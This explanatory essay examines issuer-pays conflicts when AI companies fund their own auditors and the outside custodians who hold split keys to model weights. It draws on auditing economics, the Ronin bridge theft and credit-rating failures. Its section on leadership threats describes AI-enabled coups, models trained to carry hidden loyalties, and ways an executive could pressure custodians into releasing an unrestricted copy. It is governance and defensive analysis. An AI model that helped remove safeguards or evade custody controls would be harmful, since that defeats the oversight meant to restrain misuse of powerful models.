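# Issuer-pays conflicts when AI companies fund their own auditors and outside custodians

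## Auditors, custodians and the issuer-pays arrangement

Companies that build advanced AI systems can hire outside auditors and custodians as a check on themselves. An auditor examines a company's claims, systems or compliance with rules, and reports what it finds. A custodian holds one part of a split cryptographic key, and nobody at the company can use or move the protected model until enough custodians approve. If the company chooses and pays these outsiders, the arrangement is called "issuer-pays", a term from the bond market, where the companies and governments that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings. The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the outsiders' income depends on the company they judge.

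An imaginary AI company has locked its strongest model with a key split among five outside custodians, any three of whom can unlock it together. The company pays each custodian a yearly retainer under a contract it can end. The custody agreement requires them to refuse any request to copy the model out of the company's monitored systems unless the board has approved it in writing. The chief executive writes to all five asking for an unrestricted copy, without the training and filters that make the model turn down dangerous tasks, on machines that nobody else monitors. She gives an urgent commercial reason but attaches no board approval. The agreement requires the custodians to refuse, but she runs the company that pays them.

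### Model weights and split keys

The custodian guards the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. In a 2024 study on protecting weights, the research institute RAND warned that stealing them would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters if someone copies a model's weights. Training a leading model's weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies them gets the result without doing the research. The safeguards are also often in the weights, and researchers have shown that a fairly small number of extra training examples can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact. A cunning prompt may get past a hosted model's safeguards for one conversation, but someone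 who holds the weights can make and share a permanently unrestricted version that the company cannot recall.

Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a key, and a company can split that key into shares. Rebuilding the key takes at least a set number of shares, called the threshold. If the threshold is three of five shares, the company can lose two to fire, illness or carelessness and still decrypt the weights.

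Three custodians must also refuse in order to stop the chief executive, because if only two refuse, the other three can still release the copy. She needs only one of the ten possible groups of three to cooperate. Requiring all five shares would let a single custodian block her, but losing one share would then lock everybody out. If the threshold stayed at three and the company kept two of the five shares for itself, she would need only one cooperative outsider.

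A split key protects the weights only while they stay encrypted or inside hardware that prevents their extraction. Once someone has made an unencrypted copy, the key shares no longer protect the weights, and a custodian who regrets an approval cannot undo it. Five people also could not approve every customer's question to the model, so in practice they would have to authorise ordinary service in advance and decide case by case on unusual acts, such as copying or moving the weights or removing safeguards.

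### Protection against a company's own leadership

Security planning for model weights has mostly focused on theft by foreign intelligence services, criminals or dishonest employees. Protection is uneven even against these threats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

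In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that an AI company's own leaders should be counted among the threats. They point out that anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and staff to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people. The head of an AI company might then keep the best systems for weapons design, hacking and strategy to a small circle. Or the head might direct an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after, without any human employee knowing. A model without guardrails would make such projects much easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider insiders the most significant threat, above all senior executives, who may already have the necessary permissions or may demand them.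 They write that security must be robust to "even the most senior insiders", and they suggest confining unrestricted models to interfaces that log every use, requiring several people's permission for access, or never training such models.

They concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but reply that some safeguards bind other parties, who would have to consent to the change, and that many people who would take an easy opportunity would not work to create one. A more technical difficulty is that research staff retrain models all the time, and any retraining could produce an unrestricted version, even if one set of weights is locked.

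The scenario also assumes AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, though that assumption has become less remote. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers it plausible in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. There are also reasons besides coups to want a lock that holds against executives. An executive under ordinary commercial pressure might send the same message to the five custodians, and so might an intruder who had taken over her account.

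Companies already use a weaker form of this protection, in which the second approver is a colleague. In an early post on securing frontier models, Anthropic described a system where nobody has standing access to critical machines, and anyone who needs access gives a coworker a business reason and asks for it for a limited time. When Anthropic later activated stronger protections, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls.

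This works against a lone engineer with bad intentions, but it is much less convincing against a chief executive, who can promote, move or dismiss the coworker. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023, revised many times since) used to acknowledge a similar limit. The May 2025 version excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights, from its main security standard. A complete rewrite replaced that version in February 2026.

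When custodians outside the company hold the second signature, the person providing it no longer reports to the chief executive. But if she also controls the custodians' contracts, she regains some power over them.

### The present state of outside custody

As of December 2026, no frontier AI company is known to have given outside custodians key shares for its weights. A private arrangement could exist, since companies keep some of their security secret and Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap for that reason. The companies' published documents describe internal control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that building a large model leaves many people with access to its weights. Its first line of defence is to give access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, with oversight by a dedicated team. In a passage quoted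 by *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework asks for safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", but this standard does not call for outside keyholders. None of Anthropic's goals of 19 October 2026 gives an outsider a key. The goals include central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of concerning behaviour by insiders, and a policy proposal, due on 15 December, on how to fund evaluators who work inside AI companies and protect their independence.

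*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) proposed giving each party a different portion of a model's parameters. The experiments measured how much training a party with only some of the parameters would need to restore the model's original performance. The difficulty depended more on the type and position of the missing parameters than on their number. The paper concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

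*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines shared model governance as an arrangement that allows training or use only if all parties agree, which is stricter than requiring agreement from three in five. Besides splitting, the paper discusses two other methods. One is to compute on weights that stay encrypted or divided into shares, which is about a hundred times slower even with the best current systems. The other is to use trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. The paper calls their use for shared governance hypothetical.

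Purpose-built hardware might do better. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that the model will not run outside authorised settings until an oversight body, or several parties jointly, releases a key. According to the paper, this could delay or gate deployment but would not prevent misuse inside the developer after training.

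Gekker and colleagues go further and propose a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights, do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case and permit only a short list of operations. The industry, government and civil society experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. The full device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to tampering by a hostile state would alone take between 18 months and four years. Even a perfect module would not stop an outsider from training an imitation on the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues also leave open who would generate, hold and replace the keys, and note that with today's secure chips the hardware vendor does this by default.

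A product described as custody has reached the market, but it protects the developer from its customers and does not restrain the developer's chief executive. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on this standard, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration ran on synthetic evidence and no real chips. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the standard is intended for cases where a customer runs a confidential model on its own machines and the developer wants only approved software to be able to open the weights.

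*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that is the nearest practical precedent. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, placed an Anthropic model and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute in a secure enclave, so that neither side could see the other's material. Each side could approve or deny every computation the test needed. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. An outside body thus held a working veto over the use of a company's model, but only for one evaluation, and Anthropic kept its own copy of the weights throughout.

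### Opinions and vetoes

Paid outside auditors already exist, but custody is a different job rather than a stronger kind of audit. If an auditor stays silent, the company can carry on, but if enough custodians stay silent, the model weights stay locked. An auditor influences the company through readers of the report, such as a board, regulator, customer or insurer, who may act on what they learn.

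Auditors and custodians also differ in how much time and information they have. An auditor may spend weeks inside a company, and other experts can later review the evidence and correct a poor report. The five custodians may have a few hours and little information beyond the chief executive's own account of why she needs the copy. If three of them wrongly approve her request, no later review will bring the copy back. They can also do harm by refusing a proper request in an emergency.

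A government can stop a company without holding any key. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026 to comply with a US directive blocking their use by foreign nationals. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it, but custody is attractive because it should work even when a company's leadership does not want to obey.

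### The four powers behind issuer-pays

"Issuer-pays" became a term of criticism for credit rating agencies after many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis. A similar arrangement already exists in AI security. Three of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing, model evaluation and auditing to frontier AI companies and governments. The paper discloses this, adds that its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market, and says that independent reviewers read the disclosure before judging the work. The disclosure documents a financial tie but is not evidence that the firm has ever softened a finding.

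"The company pays" can cover four separate powers that a company may hold over an auditor or a custodian.

A company can use its power to select custodians before any dispute arises. If it expects to make awkward requests, it can pick five agreeable custodians and never have to pressure them.

Whoever sets the fee influences both how much the outsider stands to lose and how much work it can afford to do. A cheap audit may be shallow even if the auditor is honest.

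When a term ends, the company can decline to renew the contract without accusing anyone or giving a reason.

A company with the power to dismiss its auditor or custodian can use it in the middle of a dispute. Dismissal is easier for others to notice, and a contract can limit it to stated causes.

The powers to select an auditor, set its fee, renew its contract and dismiss it can be held by different parties. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. The company and the Trust therefore share the power to select reviewers, but the announcement of the change does not mention fees, renewal or dismissal. A law on AI audits could take any of the four powers away from the company while still requiring it to pay for the audits.

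When a custodian is dismissed, someone must decide what happens to the custodian's key share, a problem that doesn't arise with auditors. Suppose three of the five custodians refuse the chief executive's request to unlock the model, and she ends their contracts. If they keep their shares until an independent body has approved successors, they lose their retainers but the model stays locked. If the company alone can cancel the old shares and issue new ones, she can appoint three replacements and ask again.

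## How fees and the threat of dismissal weaken a refusal

The chief executive in the example may never need to threaten her custodians, because each of them can estimate how much income they would lose by refusing. The loss is larger than one year's retainer, since a custodian who keeps the client can expect many more years of fees. Economists analysed the same problem for company auditors in the early 1980s. Much of their reasoning applies to custody, but it depends on somebody punishing misconduct later, which may be impossible in the worst case.

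### DeAngelo's account of auditor independence

An auditor has to learn a new client's systems, so the first audit should cost more than later ones. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, built a theory of independence on this cost, and Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out its steps. Once the auditor knows the client, it can charge somewhat more than its audits cost, because a replacement would have to learn the client's systems too. Firms bidding for a new client foresee these profits, and competition pushes them to give the profits up in advance by offering the first audit below cost, which accountants call low-balling.

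Suppose the first audit costs the auditor $1.5m and each later one $1m, and the auditor can charge $1.1m a year for the nine years after the first. At a discount rate of 8%, the nine annual profits of $0.1m are worth about $0.6m at the time of the first audit. A bidder can therefore offer the first audit for about $0.9m and still earn a normal return, provided the client stays. If the client leaves after a year, the auditor does not recover the roughly $0.6m it lost on the first audit.

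If a client dismisses its auditor, the auditor loses the present value of its later profits from that client, known as its quasi-rent. This potential loss gives the client bargaining power that it did not have while firms were still bidding for the work.

An auditor's other clients give it a reason to refuse. If it bends a report to please one client and somebody finds out, other clients may leave too, and the auditor loses the future profits from all of them. DeAngelo treated those profits as a bond that the auditor forfeits by cheating. A large audit firm has more to lose, so on this theory it should be more independent than a small one. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, which the theory depends on.

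The evidence for low-balling has also weakened. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, surveyed 34 studies, of which 27 had found significantly lower fees in the year a company changed auditors. They traced the result to a gap in American disclosure rules. A company that changes auditors partway through a year only has to disclose the new auditor's fee, and the new auditor has usually done only part of the year's work. When they corrected for this in a sample with 3,102 first-year audits, the discount disappeared, and new auditors appeared to charge more than usual.

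Barua and colleagues add that an early loss should not sway a rational auditor, since the money is gone whatever the auditor does next. Future income can, and an auditor may expect plenty of it without having offered a discount. The same applies to a custodian. Few organisations would be qualified to hold a key share for a frontier model, so a custodian might face little competition and earn a good profit from the first year.

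### The refusal condition

The condition below is this text's own adaptation of DeAngelo's reasoning, and nobody has tested it on real custodians. A custodian who cares only about money refuses an improper request when

p · L ≥ d · V

Here V is the custodian's income at stake, and d is the chance that it loses the retainer by refusing. If the custodian wrongly approves, p is the chance that somebody discovers it, and L is its resulting loss, which could include damages, fines and the departure of other clients. The custodian compares the expected cost of approving, p · L, with the expected cost of refusing, d · V.

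Suppose one of the five custodians earns $1.5m a year in profit from its retainer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. Discounted at 8% a year, V is 1.5 × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) / 0.08, or about $10.1m. If the custodian thinks refusing carries a 60% chance of losing the contract, a refusal costs it about $6m on average. If it thinks approving carries a 10% chance of discovery, L must be about $60m for approving to cost as much as refusing.

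That is six times everything the custodian hopes to earn from the contract. A small firm may not have $60m, and it cannot lose more than it has. A rich firm would be in the same position if its contract limited its liability to $10m, because approving would then cost it an expected $1m, compared with $6m for refusing. Research on auditors suggests that such limits matter. *Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (1999) examined whether large auditors report more accurately than small ones because they have more reputation to lose or because they have more wealth for a court to take. The evidence on lawsuits and market shares better supported the wealth explanation.

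The chief executive can lower p by asking the custodians to keep her request confidential, and raise d by mentioning that their contracts are due for review. Other people can raise p or lower d. If somebody checked every approval soon afterwards, so that p was 90%, a loss of about $7m would be enough to deter the custodian. If the contract allowed dismissal only for a few stated causes, so that d fell to 10% while p stayed at 10%, the loss would need to be about $10m.

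The condition leaves out conscience, which could lead a real custodian to refuse even at a financial loss. With L at $20m, approving costs an expected $2m, so the custodian would have to be willing to give up about $4m to do the right thing.

### Prepaid terms and other clients

If the company pays for ten years in advance and cannot cancel, the custodian loses nothing by refusing during the term. V falls to zero, unless the custodian hopes for a renewal or other work from the company. When V is zero, the condition holds even if nobody would ever discover an approval.

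A shorter prepaid term gives weaker protection, which fades as renewal approaches. Suppose the company prepays five years and the custodian hopes for five more. At the start, only the profits from the later five years are at stake. They are worth about $4.1m, so L must exceed about $24m. By the end of the fifth year, those profits are closer and worth about $6m, so L must exceed about $36m. A chief executive planning an improper request would therefore have a better chance of success when the contracts are nearly up for renewal.

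Having many clients raises L rather than lowering V. A custodian with a single client has no others to lose, so any penalty must come from courts, regulators or the like. With twenty equally profitable clients, losing the other nineteen would cost about $191m, more than three times the $60m needed, so expecting to lose only some of them can be enough. Because each client is worth the same, the profit per client cancels out of the condition, and the custodian refuses if it expects a discovered approval to drive away at least d / p other clients, which is six with the figures above. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) likewise treats fee income spread over many clients as the key private safeguard in auditing.

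A specialised custodian of model weights may not have enough clients for this to work. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so it might never have six other clients of similar value. A bank or law firm with customers in other industries could reach that number more easily.

The other clients also might not leave. A company that sells shares wants a credible auditor because investors will not trust accounts signed by a discredited one. An AI company's leadership, however, might prefer an obliging custodian, and would drop one for being too lenient only if its board, insurers or regulators insisted.

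### When nobody is left to punish the custodian

The condition assumes that courts and regulators will still be working after the approval. In the coup scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the person who obtains an unrestricted model may end up controlling them. If s is the chance that a seizure of power succeeds, the custodian suffers the loss L only when it fails, and the condition becomes

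p · (1 − s) · L ≥ d · V

In the worked example, L must exceed about $121m when s is 50% and about $604m when s is 90%. The deterrent is weakest for the request that would do the most harm. As s approaches 100%, no penalty is large enough, because the people who would have collected the fine or brought the prosecution have lost the power to do so.

A custodian would have to live under whoever took power, which is a strong reason to refuse that doesn't depend on a court. But if approval takes only three of the five custodians, it may expect three of the others to approve anyway. Its refusal would then lead to dismissal, and perhaps revenge, without preventing anything.

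L stays above zero for a custodian who believes the urgent commercial reason in the chief executive's message, because that custodian will still fear the ordinary penalties. The penalties do not deter a custodian who knows or suspects what the copy is for and expects the plan to work.

### Bias without corrupt intent

The refusal condition assumes that the custodian knows a request is improper. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market-assessed joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Similarly, a custodian must recognise an improper request before it can refuse it, and payment may distort the recognition as well as the refusal.

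Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors who give way to clients do so without ever deciding to. They call this process "moral seduction". People notice evidence for the conclusion they want and examine unwelcome evidence more critically, usually without knowing it. Professionals do this too, and many sincerely deny it.

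The drift can happen in small steps. In an example from the paper, an auditor allows an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor can't object without questioning its own earlier decision. In the third year it approves a clear violation to avoid admitting two mistakes, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering up together. A custodian could similarly release a copy one day before the board's written approval arrives, then accept an email from a single director, and later accept the chief executive's word that the board has agreed.

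The timing of the losses also discourages refusal, because refusing brings a certain loss now, while approving brings only a possible one at some unknown date. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one. The $60m in the worked example assumes a risk-neutral custodian, so a custodian with this tendency would need a larger deterrent.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for this kind of bias in 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases,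 against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p-value .037). They also chose more favourable valuations, but that difference was not significant.

No fee depended on the answers, and none of the auditors had to face a client. They also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The effect was still eight percentage points, which is modest but hard to dismiss under these conditions.

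The same paper reports two experiments on the cause, each with 112 members of the public. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of an imaginary company and an agent for each. After advising their principals, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and they earned a bonus if it was close to the $14m set by a panel of experts. In the first of these, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6m on average and buyers' agents at $9.8m. When asked how far their role had shifted their estimates, sellers' agents said about $0.9m and buyers' agents about $0.1m, which explains only a small part of the gap.

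Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the result and some the prospect of future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. The second of these experiments paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their principals. The bias remained ($16.5m against $11.3m), and knowing their principals better did not significantly increase it.

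If custodians behave like these agents, a prepaid term would remove the fear of dismissal but not the bias that comes from working for somebody. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had first argued for one side, which a custodian has no duty to do. The auditors' cases were also deliberately ambiguous. An instruction such as "Refuse unless the board has approved in writing" leaves less room for biased interpretation than a rule about goodwill or research costs, though a custodian may still have to decide whether unsigned minutes count as approval.

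### Whether reputation keeps professionals honest

Accounting firms have long replied that their reputations are worth more to them than any single client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, produced some of the best evidence for this. They argued that earlier researchers should have measured dependence on clients at the local office rather than across the whole firm. The largest client of a Big Five accounting firm made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies it audited, but the average client made up around 8% of the total for the local office that signed the audit report. If an office lost a large client, it could also lose staff, and its partners could lose income.

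Reynolds and Francis examined 6,747 American companies for the 1996 financial year, of which 2,439 were losing money or cash. Among the companies in difficulty, larger clients were more likely to receive an auditor's warning that the business might not survive another year, although an office that depended on their fees would have reason to spare them. Larger clients also had less freedom in the accounting estimates that companies can use to adjust their profits. Reynolds and Francis suggest that auditors are stricter with large clients because a failed audit of a large company brings bigger lawsuits and more damaging publicity.

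This seriously challenges the view that more income always makes auditors more lenient. In the terms of the refusal condition, L and V both grew, but L grew faster. However, the study compared large clients with small ones and assumed that auditors were objective about the small ones. If auditors were slightly lenient towards everybody who paid them, the comparison would not show it. Francis sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was then considering a ban on consulting work for audit clients, and signed the letter as KPMG Distinguished Research Professor. KPMG was one of the Big Five firms, so the title is a tie of the kind under discussion, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

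*Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality* covers 2,334 annual accounts of German companies from 2005 to 2010 and links unusually high audit fees to lower audit quality. Moore and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that there was only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audits, and that studies of consulting fees had conflicting results.

They answer the reputation argument by pointing out that the losses fall on different people at different times. A lawsuit is distant and may never come, while pressure from the client is immediate. Losing one client may also hurt the partner in charge of that client more than it hurts the accounting firm. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

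Reputation is also a weaker safeguard if moral seduction is common, because a penalty has much less effect on somebody who believes the decision is right than on somebody weighing whether to do wrong. On these grounds, Bazerman told the SEC in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* to eliminate the conflicts instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. That goes further than the experiments can support, since they did not test sanctions as large as a court can impose. A large penalty should still help deter custodians from plain violations, such as releasing a key share without any board approval, but it would help less where the agreement calls for judgment.

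### Several custodians with one payer

The chief executive needs three of her five custodians to approve an improper request. If each would wrongly approve it 20% of the time, and they decide independently, three or more would approve it 5.8% of the time. With nine custodians and a threshold of five, the probability falls to 2.0%.

Decisions are rarely fully independent. Engineers have known for decades that one event can disable all of a system's backups at once, which they call common-cause failure. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

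Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the engineers' model to AI agents that audit other AI agents. Some faults escape every auditor that shares a weakness with the system under audit, and they do so with probability γ. Otherwise each auditor misses the fault independently with probability q. The chance that all of k such auditors miss it is

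γ + (1 − γ) · qᵏ

Adding auditors shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves γ untouched.

Ghanem and Al-Bander did not apply the model to custodians, but similar arithmetic works for wrongful approvals. If half of each custodian's 20% chance of wrongly approving comes from pressure that makes all of them approve at once, γ is 10%. In the other 90% of cases, each custodian approves independently with a probability of 11.1%, which keeps each one's total at 20%. At least three of five custodians then wrongly approve 11.0% of the time, almost twice as often as before.

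| Approvals needed | Wrongful release if custodians are independent | Wrongful release if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When one company pays all five custodians, it can pressure them together by telling them in a single letter that their contracts are under review. They may also face shared pressure if the chief executive sends them all the same false report of an emergency, or if they all rely on the same law firm's advice.

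Changing who pays can help more than adding custodians. Suppose the company pays only two of the five custodians and the other three have separate payers. Those three are free of the shared pressure, though each still approves wrongly 20% of the time. The risk of a wrongful release falls to about 7.8%, compared with 10.1% for nine custodians who all depend on the company.

The fixed floor in the table comes from assuming that shared pressure always works on everyone. Similarly, Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that their own floor is an upper limit, because data on how often two auditors fail together cannot show whether some faults are impossible for every auditor to catch or merely hard.

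The difference matters for choosing a threshold. Suppose instead that pressure arises on 20% of improper requests and makes each custodian 60% likely to approve, while each is 10% likely to approve the rest. Each custodian still approves 20% of improper requests overall. At least three of five custodians then approve 14.3% of the time, and at least five of nine approve 14.7% of the time, so adding custodians makes improper approval slightly more likely. Requiring all five to approve cuts the figure to 1.6%, but leaves no spare if a share is lost. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured how real custodians respond to pressure.

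Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 instead of declaring the auditor independent or not. For control of the auditor, self-review gets 0, a second team in the same organisation gets 1, a separate organisation that the company hires and pays gets 2, and one that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. They use the same scale to grade how far the auditor's technology differs from that of the system under audit and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so evidence that is hard to falsify cannot make up for an auditor that the company controls.

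The five custodians in the example would each get a 2 on the scale for control. But the scale grades each outsider's tie to the company separately, so five custodians graded 2 can still share the same payer. The scale also does not establish how much difference a move from 2 to 3 makes. In their numerical study, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor reports 90% of the faults it finds at grade 2 and all of them at grade 3, but they chose those figures rather than measuring them.

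### The Ronin bridge

The March 2022 theft from Ronin showed that a signer can be formally separate while somebody else controls its approval. Ronin is a blockchain network for the video game Axie Infinity, and its "bridge" held users' cryptocurrency. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622m and reported that withdrawals needed approval from five of nine signers.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to the nominally separate Axie DAO. In November 2021, when the network was struggling with heavy use, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. An intruder who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five approvals needed.

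The fifth signer had given up its independence for convenience, without being bribed or threatened. Custodians of model weights would be similarly tempted to grant a standing permission if requests came often, and a chief executive could use that permission as easily as an intruder could.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) attributed the theft to the small number of signers. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine and planned to add many more signers. These changes help if the new signers keep control of their own approvals. The original nine signers would have been enough to stop this theft if the DAO had kept control of its own.

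The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a wrongful approval by custodians might stay hidden for much longer.

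## What issuer-pays did to credit ratings before 2008

Since the early 1970s, credit rating agencies have charged the borrowers whose debts they rate, so economists have decades of evidence on how this arrangement, called issuer-pays, affects an evaluator's judgment. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a particular debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three dominant agencies with Moody's and Fitch, grades debts from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to BB and below. Investors call debts rated BBB or above "investment grade" and the rest "junk". In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of a hearing on the agencies, Senator Carl Levin put the historical expected loss at less than 0.05% for AAA investments and under 1% for BBB.

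### Why issuers began to pay

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that sorted railroad bonds into letter grades. No regulation depended on the grades, and public information explained most of them. But *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) shows that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, buyers began to demand a higher return on it.

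For decades the agencies earned their money from investors who subscribed to their publications. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, discusses several possible reasons for the change. Cheap photocopying let investors share a manual that only one had bought. The bankruptcy of the railroad Penn Central in 1970 alarmed lenders, which may have made other borrowers willing to pay for ratings to reassure them. Regulators had also restricted banks to investment-grade bonds since the 1930s, so issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks.

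A rating agency that charges issuers can publish its ratings free to everyone. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that the model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest.

### How a mortgage security got its rating

In the years before 2008, the agencies' fastest-growing business was rating securities that investment banks built from home loans. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the income among layers called tranches. Borrowers' payments went to the top tranche first and the bottom tranche last, so the lower tranches absorbed the first losses.

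The bank sent data on the loans to one or more agencies. An analyst ran the data through a model that estimated how much the pool might lose. That estimate determined how large the lower tranches, which absorbed losses first, had to be for the top tranche to earn a AAA rating.

Suppose the pool holds $1bn of mortgages. If the agency expects losses of up to 25% in a severe downturn, it will require $250m of lower tranches, which leaves $750m for the AAA tranche. If it settles on 20%, the AAA tranche grows to $800m. If buyers demand 5.5% a year on AAA securities and an average of 8% on the rest, moving that $50m into the AAA tranche saves $1.25m a year in interest.

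After the analyst and the bank discussed the estimate, a committee at the agency voted on the rating. The bank then sold the securities, and a separate surveillance group at the agency took over checking whether the rating was still accurate.

The bank could pressure the agencies in several ways. It chose which ones to hire, and it seldom needed all three. It learned the likely rating before committing itself, so an agency that wanted a thicker cushion against losses could lose the deal to a rival. An agency earned most of its fee only if the deal closed, so refusing could leave it with little pay for work already done. The bank would also soon have another deal to rate. A manufacturer might issue a bond every few years, but a fairly small group of investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, and each could take a long series of future deals elsewhere. In terms of the refusal condition,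 each bank put much of an agency's income at stake.

Banks then repeated the process by combining lower tranches from many pools, such as the BBB tranches of 100 different pools, into a new security called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which had its own AAA tranche. CDOs created new demand for lower-rated tranches, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the body Congress set up to investigate the crisis, described as otherwise hard to sell.

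### What the official investigations found

The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3bn in 2002 to more than $6bn in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736bn of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the Senate hearing that his group's revenue had grown tenfold in ten years and its volume of ratings five- or sixfold, but its staff had not grown similarly.

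In July 2007, as more borrowers fell behind on their mortgages, Moody's and S&P cut hundreds of ratings within days. Many of the downgrades were of subprime securities, which contained loans to borrowers with weak credit records. By February 2010, the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the subprime securities rated AAA in 2006 and 91% of those rated AAA in 2007.

The eventual losses on these securities were smaller than the downgrades suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed privately issued mortgage securities to the end of 2013. Those that started at AAA had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones among them had lost less. The average loss was still more than forty times the 0.05% that Levin gave as the historical ceiling. CDOs did much more harm. By early 2009 financial institutions had written down over half a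 trillion dollars, and NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* attributes more than $200bn of that to severely downgraded CDOs.

Internal messages show how commercial pressure reached the analysts. In March 2005 an S&P employee complained that a new model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share" (Alt-A loans are a grade above subprime). Another wrote in 2006 that people were so beholden to their biggest issuers that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome". This sounds much like the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues described in auditors.

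In June 2007 a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to Moody's fees for one deal on the assumption that the agency would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees. Senator Carl Levin had the longer version of the exchange added to the record and called Moody's reply welcome.

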